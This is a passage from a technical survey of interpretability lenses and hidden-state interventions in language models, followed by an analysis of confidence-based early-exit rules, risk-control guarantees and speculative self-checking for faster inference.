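Whether a model has overridden an answer depends on whether it was relying on that answer, which a lens alone can't show. Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever raises the score of "Canberra" at layer 5 stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it, but it may be too small to affect the final answer. Suppose the state at layer 5 puts Canberra 1 point ahead of Sydney, and later layers add another 9 by working out the capital again from the word "Australia". The model would still answer Canberra without the early lead. A tuned lens or a probe may even detect information that no later layer uses.

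Interventions directly test whether the model uses what a lens reads. Removing that information from a hidden state shows whether the answer depended on it, and inserting it shows whether it is enough to change the answer.

### Do the tuned lens and the model depend on the same directions?

Belrose and colleagues first looked for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the tuned lens. To erase a direction $v$, they set the state's component along it to its average over many texts, so that it no longer carries information about any one text. If $r(h,v)$ is the state after erasure, the influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is

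$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

They searched for the direction that most influenced the lens, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction in the model itself, at every position at once, and ran the remaining layers.

At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

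This makes it unlikely that the tuned lens mostly reads parts of the state that the model doesn't use, at least at this layer. It doesn't confirm any particular reading, because the directions come from a search and need not correspond to words. Part of the correlation may also come from the size of the change. If states vary widely along a direction, replacing that component with its average is a large change for both the lens and the model.

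A direction could also matter to both but affect them differently. Erasing it might move the lens from Canberra to Sydney and the model from Canberra to Melbourne. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia-160M. At one position at a time, they replaced the state's components along these directions with those from a randomly chosen text. They then compared the change in the lens's reading, the stimulus, with the change in the model's output, the response. Let $s_v$ and $r_v$ be the changes in the log-probability of token $v$ in the lens and in the model, each measured relative to its weighted average over the vocabulary. The alignment is

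$$\frac{\sum_v w_v s_v r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v r_v^2}},$$

where $w_v$ is the model's original probability for the token, so rare tokens count for little. It is 1 when both distributions change in the same way and 0 when the changes are unrelated.

The alignment between changes in a lens's reading and changes in the model's output rose with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Some rise is expected, because near the output few layers remain that could respond differently from the lens.

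### Moving a sentiment answer into a multiple-choice question

Gupta and colleagues moved states from sentiment prompts into multiple-choice questions. Moving them at early layers left the letter answers unchanged, while moving them at late layers made the model produce sentiment labels. The experiment also tests the tuned lens, which they did not use to choose what to change.

After a transplant at an early layer, enough layers remained for attention to bring in the question and its options from the earlier positions. From the depth of the switch onward, the state at the last position affects the kind of answer more than the surrounding prompt does.

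The tuned lens placed this switch at about the same depth as patching did in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. The agreement in those three models is good evidence for the lens, because the patching results don't depend on it.

One could find out when the model chooses between "positive" and "negative" by moving states from prompts with positive reviews into prompts with negative reviews. Both prompts have the same kind of answer, so a change in the label would show that the moved state had determined the choice.

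### Swapping one concept for another

The Jacobian lens allows a narrower change than transplanting a whole state, and Gurnee and colleagues use it throughout *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each layer, the J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden state. To swap a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, compute the state's coordinates along them, $c=V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and exchange the two numbers:

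$$h' = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c)-c).$$

If a state has a coordinate of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", swapping them gives it 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same.

They applied such a swap, from "spider" to "ant", at every position of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, though neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. In another test, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. After a swap from "fight" to "light", the second line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme was already influencing the rest of the line.

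They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, each time replacing the concept in that step with a random one from the same category. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage to the state would rarely produce the right answer to a different question, so these successes are strong evidence that the inserted concept can determine the answer.

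But the direction for "spider" might include a little of "8", so that the swap inserts the answer itself. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. If they had worked by inserting the answer, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

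Another control tested whether the part of the state that the J-lens reads is special, or whether any representation of the concept would do. For 90 questions, the researchers built a separate direction for the intermediate concept by averaging the model's states over other prompts that imply it. They split this direction into a part that a combination of 25 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values. So the remainder mostly worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the part that the lens reads.

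J-lens directions also had more effect than those of the other lenses. On multi-step questions, erasing them changed the output about twice as much as erasing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions, and swaps along them succeeded considerably more often. Barez and colleagues write that the older lenses are largely not useful for interventions. That seems too strong, since erasing the older lenses' directions still changed the output about half as much.

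Part of this advantage comes from how the J-lens is built. It measures how small changes to a state affect the model's output, so adding a word's J-lens direction should make the model output that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested this in 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters by adding the directions for 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each model. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of these words then ranked first among 1,500 candidates. In the other, Qwen3-8B, 52% did so at that depth and 98.7% at a later one. These results show that the directions work as designed, but not that the models rely on them in ordinary use. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is more informative because the model never outputs "ant" but uses it to compute something else.

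### Readings the model doesn't use, and information the lens doesn't show

A model can use what a lens reads for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings during all four. They then swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. For these two tasks, the model must have relied on some other representation of the language, perhaps taken directly from the words of the passage.

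The lens can also miss information that the model uses. In eleven texts with lines of limited width, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, yet the J-lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the J-lens did show numbers, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

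Even a concept the model uses may not be its intended answer. In 63 prompts, a sentence implied a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. The model was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Erasing the direction for "France" in the early part of the J-lens's useful range, at 38% to 54% of the model's depth, hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the task was to avoid France, the model wrongly named it about five times as often. Erasing the same direction at 75% to 92% of the depth made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. A middle-layer reading of "France" can therefore be part of how the model avoids that answer, so it doesn't necessarily show an early decision to say "France".

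Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues asked four questions about each of several countries, months, animals and number words, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They used the same swap whatever the question. It produced the right answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Most failures involved concepts that had registered only weakly in the lens readings before the swap. The failures with number words could mean that the model doesn't rely on "seven" in this form when it computes with small numbers, or that it uses a representation that the direction for the token "seven" doesn't capture.

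*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* was less successful with interventions on Minerva-7B. It erased the direction of a false claim on 25 prompts, and the response got worse on three of them. The paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading. This is weak evidence against the much larger tests on Claude, because 18 of the prompts were of one type, questions that presupposed something false, and the automatic scoring of the interventions was unreliable.

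### Do top tokens become fixed in order because the model decides on them in order?

The example in which "toy", "ball" and "ribbon" became fixed one after another comes from a larger test. Lioubashevski and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL at 60,000 positions in news articles and analysed those where the top token became fixed within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top-ranked token became fixed first, then the second-ranked, then the third-ranked. They suggest that the model performs a series of tasks, fixing the token at each rank before moving on to the next.

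The order is a tendency with many exceptions. To measure it, they compared pairs of ranks at each position. A pair counts as concordant if the higher-ranked token became fixed at an earlier layer, and as discordant if it became fixed later or at the same layer. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The average was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in the expected order. This is still better than chance, which is below 50% because ties count as failures.

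They also trained a simple classifier to tell from a hidden state which rank the model was "working on". They balanced the training data across layers so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the depth. Then they repeated both tests on an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights.

| GPT2-XL | Average $\tau$ | Positions with $\tau$ above 0 | Classifier accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
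| Trained | 0.187 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 20.0% |
| Untrained | 0.082 | 49.5% | 86.1% | 33.3% |

The untrained model has no knowledge for choosing the next word, yet its top tokens also tend to become fixed in order, and the classifier can still identify the stage. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the ordering is inherent in the architecture. The ordering is therefore poor evidence of a decision, although training seems to add something, since the ordering was stronger in the trained model.

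Simple statistics could produce some of this ordering. Suppose an untrained model's scores are roughly like $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected gap between the $k$th and the $(k+1)$th largest is then about

$$\frac{\sigma}{k\sqrt{2\ln n}}.$$

The gap between first and second place is about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. As the residual stream grows, each new update is smaller relative to it and can reverse only narrow gaps. First place would therefore tend to settle earliest, even if every update were random.

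An intervention on the trained model gives the task account limited further support. Lioubashevski and colleagues took 200 pairs of positions at most 40 tokens apart, where the model's final top token was the same but the saturation layers were at least ten apart. In one pair, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction became fixed at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they fed the state after layer 25 at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the", the prediction at "the" became fixed at layer 26.

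States taken from the saturation layer or any of the next five layers had this effect in a high share of pairs, and states from earlier layers almost never did. Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret this as a switch, a signal in the state that the first task is complete. But from the saturation layer onward, the state already ranks the shared final token first, so the transplant may work just because it brings in "artist", which the later layers would have favoured anyway. Because both positions lead to the same token, the test also can't show any effect on the model's final choice.

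Pairs with different final tokens would separate the two explanations. If the transplanted state carried a general signal to stop changing the top-ranked token, the receiving position might keep whichever token it already ranked first. If the state carried only its own prediction, the receiving position would either switch to that token or follow its surrounding context instead. Lioubashevski and colleagues chose pairs with the same final token to avoid a conflict between predictions, which makes the result easier to interpret but leaves this question open.

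### States the model would never produce

All these interventions create states that may never arise in normal use. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", the state has an ant's coordinate but may still contain a spider's other features, such as its connection with webs. If the model then answers 6, we know that later layers can use the inserted concept. We are less sure that they normally get the number of legs this way, because they might respond differently to a state whose parts are consistent. Doubling the strength of a swap makes an unnatural state more likely, so the 25 additional successes in the broader test are weaker evidence than the first 76.

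Erasing a direction by setting it to its average has a similar problem. If a component is usually either strongly positive or strongly negative, its average may be near zero, a value that almost never occurs. The output could then change a lot because the value is unusual, rather than because the model needed the lost information. Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk in their stimulus-response test by taking replacement values from real texts. The model does produce these values, but their combination with the rest of the state may still be new.

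Transplanting a complete state avoids mixing parts of two states, but it places the state after text from a different prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the last position held a sentiment answer while the earlier positions held an exam question. Using prompts that differ by a single word, such as "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of France is", would make this mismatch much smaller.

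A control that disturbs the model's state by a similar amount helps separate the effect of removing a specific concept from general damage. In the France test, Gurnee and colleagues also made an equally large change along the direction of another concept from the same category. The model then failed to avoid the implied answer far less often than when they erased the implied concept, so most of the effect came from removing that concept. Even with this control, the model might handle the same task differently when its state is undisturbed.

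## Do confidence-based stopping rules know when an answer is final?

Interventions on hidden states take extra runs of the model, so an exit rule can't use them and usually relies on confidence instead. Common confidence measures help predict whether the top token will change, but they provide much less information than an ideal rule would need.

### The exit rule and its signals

The rule of Schuster and colleagues computes a confidence score $c_\ell$ between 0 and 1 after each layer $\ell$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda_\ell$. The model exits at layer

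$$e = \min\{\ell : c_\ell \ge \lambda_\ell\}$$

and outputs the top token of that layer's reading. If no layer reaches its threshold, the model runs to the end as usual. Most systems use one threshold for all layers. Schuster and colleagues also tried lowering it as the output gets longer, because a wrong word early in a summary can affect everything after it.

They tested three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the layer's two highest token probabilities. The second is the cosine similarity between the hidden states after two successive layers, on the theory that the prediction will stay the same once the state stops changing. The third comes from a linear classifier trained to predict from the hidden state whether the layer's top token matches the final layer's.

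Other systems, such as Ma and colleagues' two-token method SimExit, stop when the entropy of the reading is low. Patience rules stop once several layers in a row agree on the top token. In the Canberra example, a rule with a patience of two layers would stop at layer 6 with the right city, whatever the probabilities.

*RKSC* (2026) stops at a layer if the entropy is low and has barely changed since the previous layer. When the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B checked its own candidate reasoning, this rule always stopped it early, at layer 18.4 on average. The paper concludes that the distribution is stable by then. But entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If one layer gives Sydney 0.9 and the next gives Canberra 0.9, the entropy can be identical although the answer has changed.

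Similarity between successive states has a related weakness, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) compared several signals halfway up the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a trained linear map much like the tuned lens. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. The similarity of successive states was almost unrelated to acceptability, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11.

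A linear classifier on the hidden state did somewhat better. It scored an acceptable exit higher than an unacceptable one 59% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of text. Confidence computed from the reading's probabilities did so 78% to 85% of the time, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

It is less clear which probability-based score is best. Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, found that entropy separated right from wrong exits better than the top probability or the gap did in all six Pythia models he tested. In Kaplan's tests, the three scores gave acceptance rates within about two percentage points of one another.

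How engineers train the exit may matter more. Valade attached small output networks, called heads, to intermediate layers. Heads that began as copies of the model's own output head remained too confident when they were wrong. Heads that began with random weights learned to give high-entropy predictions when unsure, which an exit rule needs.

### What happens to the skipped layers?

An early exit also affects later tokens. Suppose "Canberra" exits at layer 5 of 8 and the next token runs through all 8 layers. Attention in layers 6 to 8 then needs the states for "Canberra" from those layers, but the model never computed them.

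Schuster and colleagues copy the exit layer's state to the layers above, as if those skipped layers had left it unchanged. They measured the effect with an oracle that always picks the same token as the last layer, so only the copied states can make its output diverge. The loss was just 0.08 ROUGE-L points. But each skipped layer has to compute its own attention inputs from the copied state. When the researchers copied the exit layer's attention inputs instead, the score fell from 38.24 to 23.02.

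Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compared four remedies for missing states on Llama 3.2 1B. Recomputing the states when a later token needs them loses much of the time saved. Forbidding any token to go deeper than the one before it avoids the gap but rules out many exits. Copying states is quicker but less accurate. Hiding the affected tokens from the upper layers hurts quality, so the model has to exit later. They estimate that without the penalty from missing states and the overhead of deciding when to exit, the model could run 3.3 times as fast with a 6% drop in accuracy, but none of the four remedies removed that penalty.

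Their own method sends an exiting token through compressed copies of the skipped layers, which fill in the missing states. It made models 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. But the token still passes through an approximation of every skipped layer, so a correct output doesn't show that the answer was settled at the exit.

When a model serves many users at once, the tokens in a batch may be ready to exit at different layers. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) found that applying the majority's exit decision to the whole batch lost most of the early-exit model's accuracy. Waiting until every token was ready preserved accuracy, but the batch almost never exited early.

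### How far do real rules fall short of the oracle?

The table compares Schuster and colleagues' oracle with their three real stopping rules. Each rule's threshold limits the average loss in quality to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average layers used, out of 8 | Oracle | Gap between top two | Similarity of states | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.5 | 3.75 | 7.97 | 6.49 |
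| Translation | 1.3 | 3.19 | 7.68 | 5.05 |
| Question answering | 1.2 | 1.65 | 3.13 | 3.36 |

On news summaries, the best rule needed about two and a half times as many layers as the oracle, and the similarity rule saved almost nothing. With an allowed loss of 0.05, or 5 ROUGE-L points, the best rule used 1.73 layers, close to the oracle's number, but the oracle lost only 0.08 points. When the summary could differ from the full model's own by at most 0.1, the three rules used 5.73, 8.00 and 7.16 layers.

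The gap between the rule and the oracle arises mostly because confidence is a poor sign that an answer is final, but it somewhat overstates the problem. The oracle stops at the first layer that agrees with the output, even if later layers would have switched to another token and back, and no rule could be expected to recognise such a chance match. Schuster and colleagues also chose cautious thresholds to meet a statistical guarantee.

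The oracle's figure also depends on training. Schuster and colleagues trained every layer of their model to predict the next token, while ordinary training does this only for the last layer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) examined one coding example from Llama 7B, a 32-layer model trained in the ordinary way. Its tokens needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. For one token, "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. An exit during that interval would have given the wrong token, although a much earlier one could have been right.

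Using fewer layers doesn't always save time. Computing a gap or an entropy requires unembedding the state, which, according to Kaplan, takes about as much work as five layers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4 layers in one with 7 billion. The linear classifier skips this step. When differences from the full summary were limited to 0.1, it used more layers than the gap rule (7.16 against 5.73) but gave almost the same speedup (1.42 times against 1.41).

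### Does 90% confidence mean the same on every text?

Kaplan measured how high the confidence threshold had to be for 90% of the tokens that exited early to be acceptable, using an exit at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. The threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems, 0.62 for extracting facts from news passages, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. If the task isn't known in advance, a system has to use 0.98 for everything. At that threshold, only 50% of the arithmetic tokens exited early, compared with 96% at 0.30.

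The models failed most visibly on arithmetic, even though it is the safest material for early exit by this measure. Kaplan gave three models 60 problems, and each model solved all of them when run in full. With an exit halfway through the layers and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased these scores to 11, 34 and 40, so it helped two of the models but barely helped the first.

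The model that solved 12 problems had an acceptance rate of 87.4% on arithmetic, its highest on any kind of text. A typical solution is about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five tokens contain the answer, so errors in those five hardly affect the average. The measure is also less strict just before a number, where several digits may be plausible. When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the early-exit model wrote a sensible introduction and then "Miles: 1000", a number that does not appear in the question.

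Errors also accumulate, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for later tokens. When Kaplan made Qwen2.5-0.5B exit at layer 12 for every token, the text typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens. Refitting the linear map on the model's own degraded text made its output far less improbable under the full model, but extended the coherent stretch to only nine tokens.

### What does risk control guarantee?

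An engineer could choose the lowest threshold that works well on a sample of prompts, but it might have done well by luck. Schuster and colleagues correct for this with risk control, a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit. Let $D$ measure how much an early-exit output differs from the full model's, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete one. The guarantee is

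$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[D] \le \delta\big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The expectation is the average over future prompts, and $\delta$ is the largest average difference the user will tolerate. The probability is over the random choice of calibration prompts, which are used to set the threshold. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, at most one calibration in 20 would produce a threshold whose average difference exceeds $\delta$, but users can't tell whether theirs is one of these.

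The procedure starts with a strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it measures the average difference $\hat E$ on $n$ calibration prompts and computes

$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta-\hat E)^2}.$$

The threshold passes if $p \le \epsilon$. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed, or runs the full model if none did. With 1,000 prompts and both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a threshold passes only if the measured difference is at most about 0.011. Schuster and colleagues used a tighter formula in practice, but any such test requires a safety margin, which grows as the sample shrinks.

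The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 prompts, of which 950 are routine and 50 ask about drug doses. If early exit changes none of the routine answers but gives a completely different answer to every dosage question, the average difference is 50/1,000 = 0.05. This satisfies $\delta = 0.05$, even though the system fails on every dosage question. A system in which all 1,000 answers differ by 0.05, perhaps in a word or two, would also satisfy it.

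Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, made risk control less costly. One of their methods drops the high-probability requirement and controls the loss on average over possible calibration samples. If each answer either counts as an error or doesn't, it accepts a threshold when

$$\frac{n\hat E + 1}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

With 100 examples and a tolerance of 0.05, this allows four errors. On image classifiers, with 100 calibration examples and a permitted accuracy loss of 5%, it cut the number of layers run by about 61% on average, compared with about 46% for the high-probability method.

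On the summarising model, their high-probability method also saved more layers than Schuster and colleagues' method under the same guarantee. Part of the gain comes from giving credit when an early exit beats the full model. But the method assumes that predictions improve with depth on average, and Halawi and colleagues found that accuracy can fall with depth when the prompt contains false examples.

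Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't control the worst losses and hold only if future data comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, tested what happens when the data changes, using rules for a different kind of early exit that cuts short a model's written reasoning. They calibrated the rules on one task and applied them to another. Stopping early was allowed to turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of all questions, but the rules exceeded this limit in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Recalibrating on the new task brought the loss back under the limit every time.

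If engineers know how the new data differ, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control to use such weights, but very uneven weights can require a much larger sample. A full guarantee would also have to account for errors in estimating the weights. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which certifies when a model should decline to answer, states that no such guarantee is possible for unforeseen changes.

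### Overconfident exits and changing data

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) tests BERT-large, a 24-layer text classifier, on a task with two classes. At layer 4, the model gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of the examples. A confidence threshold of 0.7 at that layer would let all of those examples exit with the wrong answer.

One early-exit system uses a small network trained to estimate how reliable each exit's confidence is, and multiplies the confidence by this estimate. It also adjusts its threshold as new data arrive, trying ten values between 0.5 and 1 and increasingly choosing those that give high adjusted confidence with little computation. Adjusting the threshold this way doesn't require knowing the right answers.

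They tested it on image captioning by adding noise to the images. CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with captions written by people.

| | CIDEr, little noise | CIDEr, heavy noise | Speedup, little noise | Speedup, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 142.5 | 128.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule of Schuster and colleagues | 131.5 | 110.3 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Bajpai and Hanawal | 139.7 | 125.5 | 1.70 | 1.81 |

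Bajpai and Hanawal adapted the stopping rule of Schuster and colleagues to captioning. With that rule, the shortfall from the full model grew from 11 points to 18 as the images got noisier. Yet the system ran faster on the noisier images, presumably because it exited earlier. A good measure of finality should have made it exit later. The adaptive system also ran faster, but its shortfall stayed at about 3 points.

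Bajpai and Hanawal prove a limit on their system's errors, but the proof assumes that the reliability estimate is close to the real chance that the answer is right. The network that makes the estimate was trained on the original training data, so it could become overconfident on different data too. The captioning results are encouraging for added noise, but other changes could affect the estimate differently.

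### Exiting before bad context takes effect

In all these systems, early exit has to match the full model's output or its quality. But the full model may do worse than an early layer if its prompt contains false examples or a misleading document. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares early exit with the same model's answer to the question alone, without that added material.

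Their system exits at the first layer whose confidence reaches the threshold. If no layer does, it discards the context and answers the bare question. The loss for one question is

$$\ell_c = (\text{error with context and early exit}) - (\text{error without context}).$$

When each answer is either right or wrong, the loss is 1 if the context changes a right answer to a wrong one, −1 if it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that, with high probability, the average loss stays below a chosen tolerance.

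The statistical test requires losses between 0 and 1. Schuster and colleagues count every negative loss as zero to meet this requirement, which ignores the benefit of helpful context. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to $(\ell_c+1)/2$ and the tolerance in the same way, so a tolerance of 0.05 becomes 0.525.

The tests covered eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and questions about short passages with a T5 model. Calibration used equal parts helpful and harmful context. The average loss stayed within the tolerance in every case. At a tolerance of 0.05, the classification models used 53% fewer layers than when negative losses were counted as zero. On the passage questions, the reduction was up to 81.8%.

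The system fell back to the question alone for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. It responded to the quality of the passage, but still used the passage in 97% of the misleading cases. When it did fall back in those cases, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time, judged against answers generated by GPT-5 because the dataset has no correct answers for these questions. Exits also had to be blocked in the first half of the layers because the models often assigned high confidence to wrong answers there.

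Averaging can hide harm because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. Suppose half the prompts have helpful context, with an average loss of −0.2, and half have harmful context, with an average loss of 0.3. The overall average is 0.05, so the system meets its tolerance, although harmful context lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points. In the experiments, the loss measured only on prompts with false examples sometimes exceeded the tolerance. Counting negative losses as zero is more cautious, but it didn't always prevent this. Wynn and colleagues also note that their method offers no strong guarantee for the worst individual prompts.

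### Letting the remaining layers check the guess

Another approach treats the early token as a draft that the full model then checks. Elhoushi and colleagues first train the model to predict the next token at earlier layers. During training they skip layers at random, the later ones more often, so that the model relies less on its upper layers. They also train it to predict the next token from the states at intermediate layers, using its usual unembedding.

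The trained model then drafts several tokens in a row, exiting at the same early layer each time. The remaining layers process all the drafted positions at once, which is faster than one by one, and give the full model's choice at each. The system keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, replaces the token there with the full model's, and starts drafting again from that point. If the model always picks its top token, the text is the same as it would be without early exit. The check also solves the problem of missing states, because it computes them for every token the system keeps.

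A wrong guess therefore costs time but doesn't change the output. As an invented example, take a 32-layer model that drafts four tokens with its first eight layers, and assume that checking four positions takes as long as checking one. Each round takes the time of $4 \times 8 + 24 = 56$ layers. If each drafted token matches the full model's with probability $a$, a round produces on average

$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3$$

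tokens. With $a = 0.8$ this is 2.95 tokens, or 19 layers' worth of time per token instead of 32. With $a = 0.4$ it is 1.62 tokens, or about 34 layers' worth, which is slower than running the model normally. Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times, depending on the task.

Confidence is still useful in such a system for choosing where each drafted token exits. Valade uses the first head that is confident enough. An overconfident head wastes time but doesn't change the final answer, because the full model checks the drafts. The full model accepted these drafts at 1.66 times the rate of LayerSkip drafts with hand-tuned settings.

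*SpecEE* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small network trained to decide when to exit. A separate draft model first suggests a few candidate tokens, so the system doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary at every layer. If the final token is among them, its probability tends to jump at some layer. Otherwise, all the candidates' probabilities usually stay low. The network looks for this jump in the candidates' scores and probabilities. Llama2-7B ran 2.25 times as fast on a data-centre chip and 2.43 times as fast on a laptop. The system includes a correction step, but Xu and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy rather than identical output.

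Checking a draft against the full model protects only against mistakes that the early exit introduces. If false examples in the prompt lead the full model to a wrong answer, the check will replace a correct early guess with that wrong answer. Wynn and colleagues designed their system to avoid this.

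## How does this vary with architecture, size and training?

Many early-exit results come from older models such as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that most newer models have fewer layers that can be skipped. They show that a system can skip very little of most recent models if it applies the unadjusted output head to intermediate layers, but their explanation of why models differ is less well supported.

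### A score for early exit

Wei and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Mamba families on 100 prompts from each of four datasets. These covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science and programming. At every layer they applied the logit lens and computed the cosine similarity $S_\ell$ between its token scores and those at the output. They then combined this similarity with the skip ratio $w_\ell$, the share of layers that an exit at layer $\ell$ would save:

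$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\,w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{L-\ell}{L}.$$

Here $\tilde S_\ell$ is the similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets its weight relative to the skip ratio. At layer 24 of a 32-layer model, the skip ratio is 0.25. If the rescaled similarity is 0.7 and the two count equally ($\alpha = 1/2$), the result is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.42. The average of this value over all layers except the last is the model's early-exit adaptability score.

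This score has a narrow range. With equal weights, and a cosine of 0 rescaled to 0.5, a model whose intermediate scores have no similarity to its output still gets about 0.47. A model with perfect similarity at every layer gets only about 0.67, because the skip ratio shrinks towards the output. Wei and colleagues scored 19 models, and the results ranged from 0.35 to 0.59.

They also used an oracle to measure how many layers a system could skip. The oracle exits at the first layer whose token scores are similar enough to the final ones. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

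| Model | Score | MMLU accuracy, full and early exit (%) | Layers skipped, MMLU | GSM8K accuracy, full and early exit (%) | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41, 38 | 4.69% | 21, 17 | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54, 52 | 0.18% | 37, 33 | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 76, 73 | 0.32% | 85, 82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24, 24 | 0.00% | 53, 53 | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41, 39 | 0.10% | 54, 51 | 0.62% |
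| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 74, 69 | 7.26% | 61, 57 | 4.48% |

The largest of these savings is only about one layer in 14. Wei and colleagues describe the score as broadly consistent with the oracle's results. But Qwen3-8B's score is almost as high as Llama2-7B's, and on MMLU it could skip only one layer in a thousand, compared with about one in 21 for Llama2-7B. The score averages over all layers, so moderate similarity through much of the model raises it, but a safe exit requires very high similarity at one layer.

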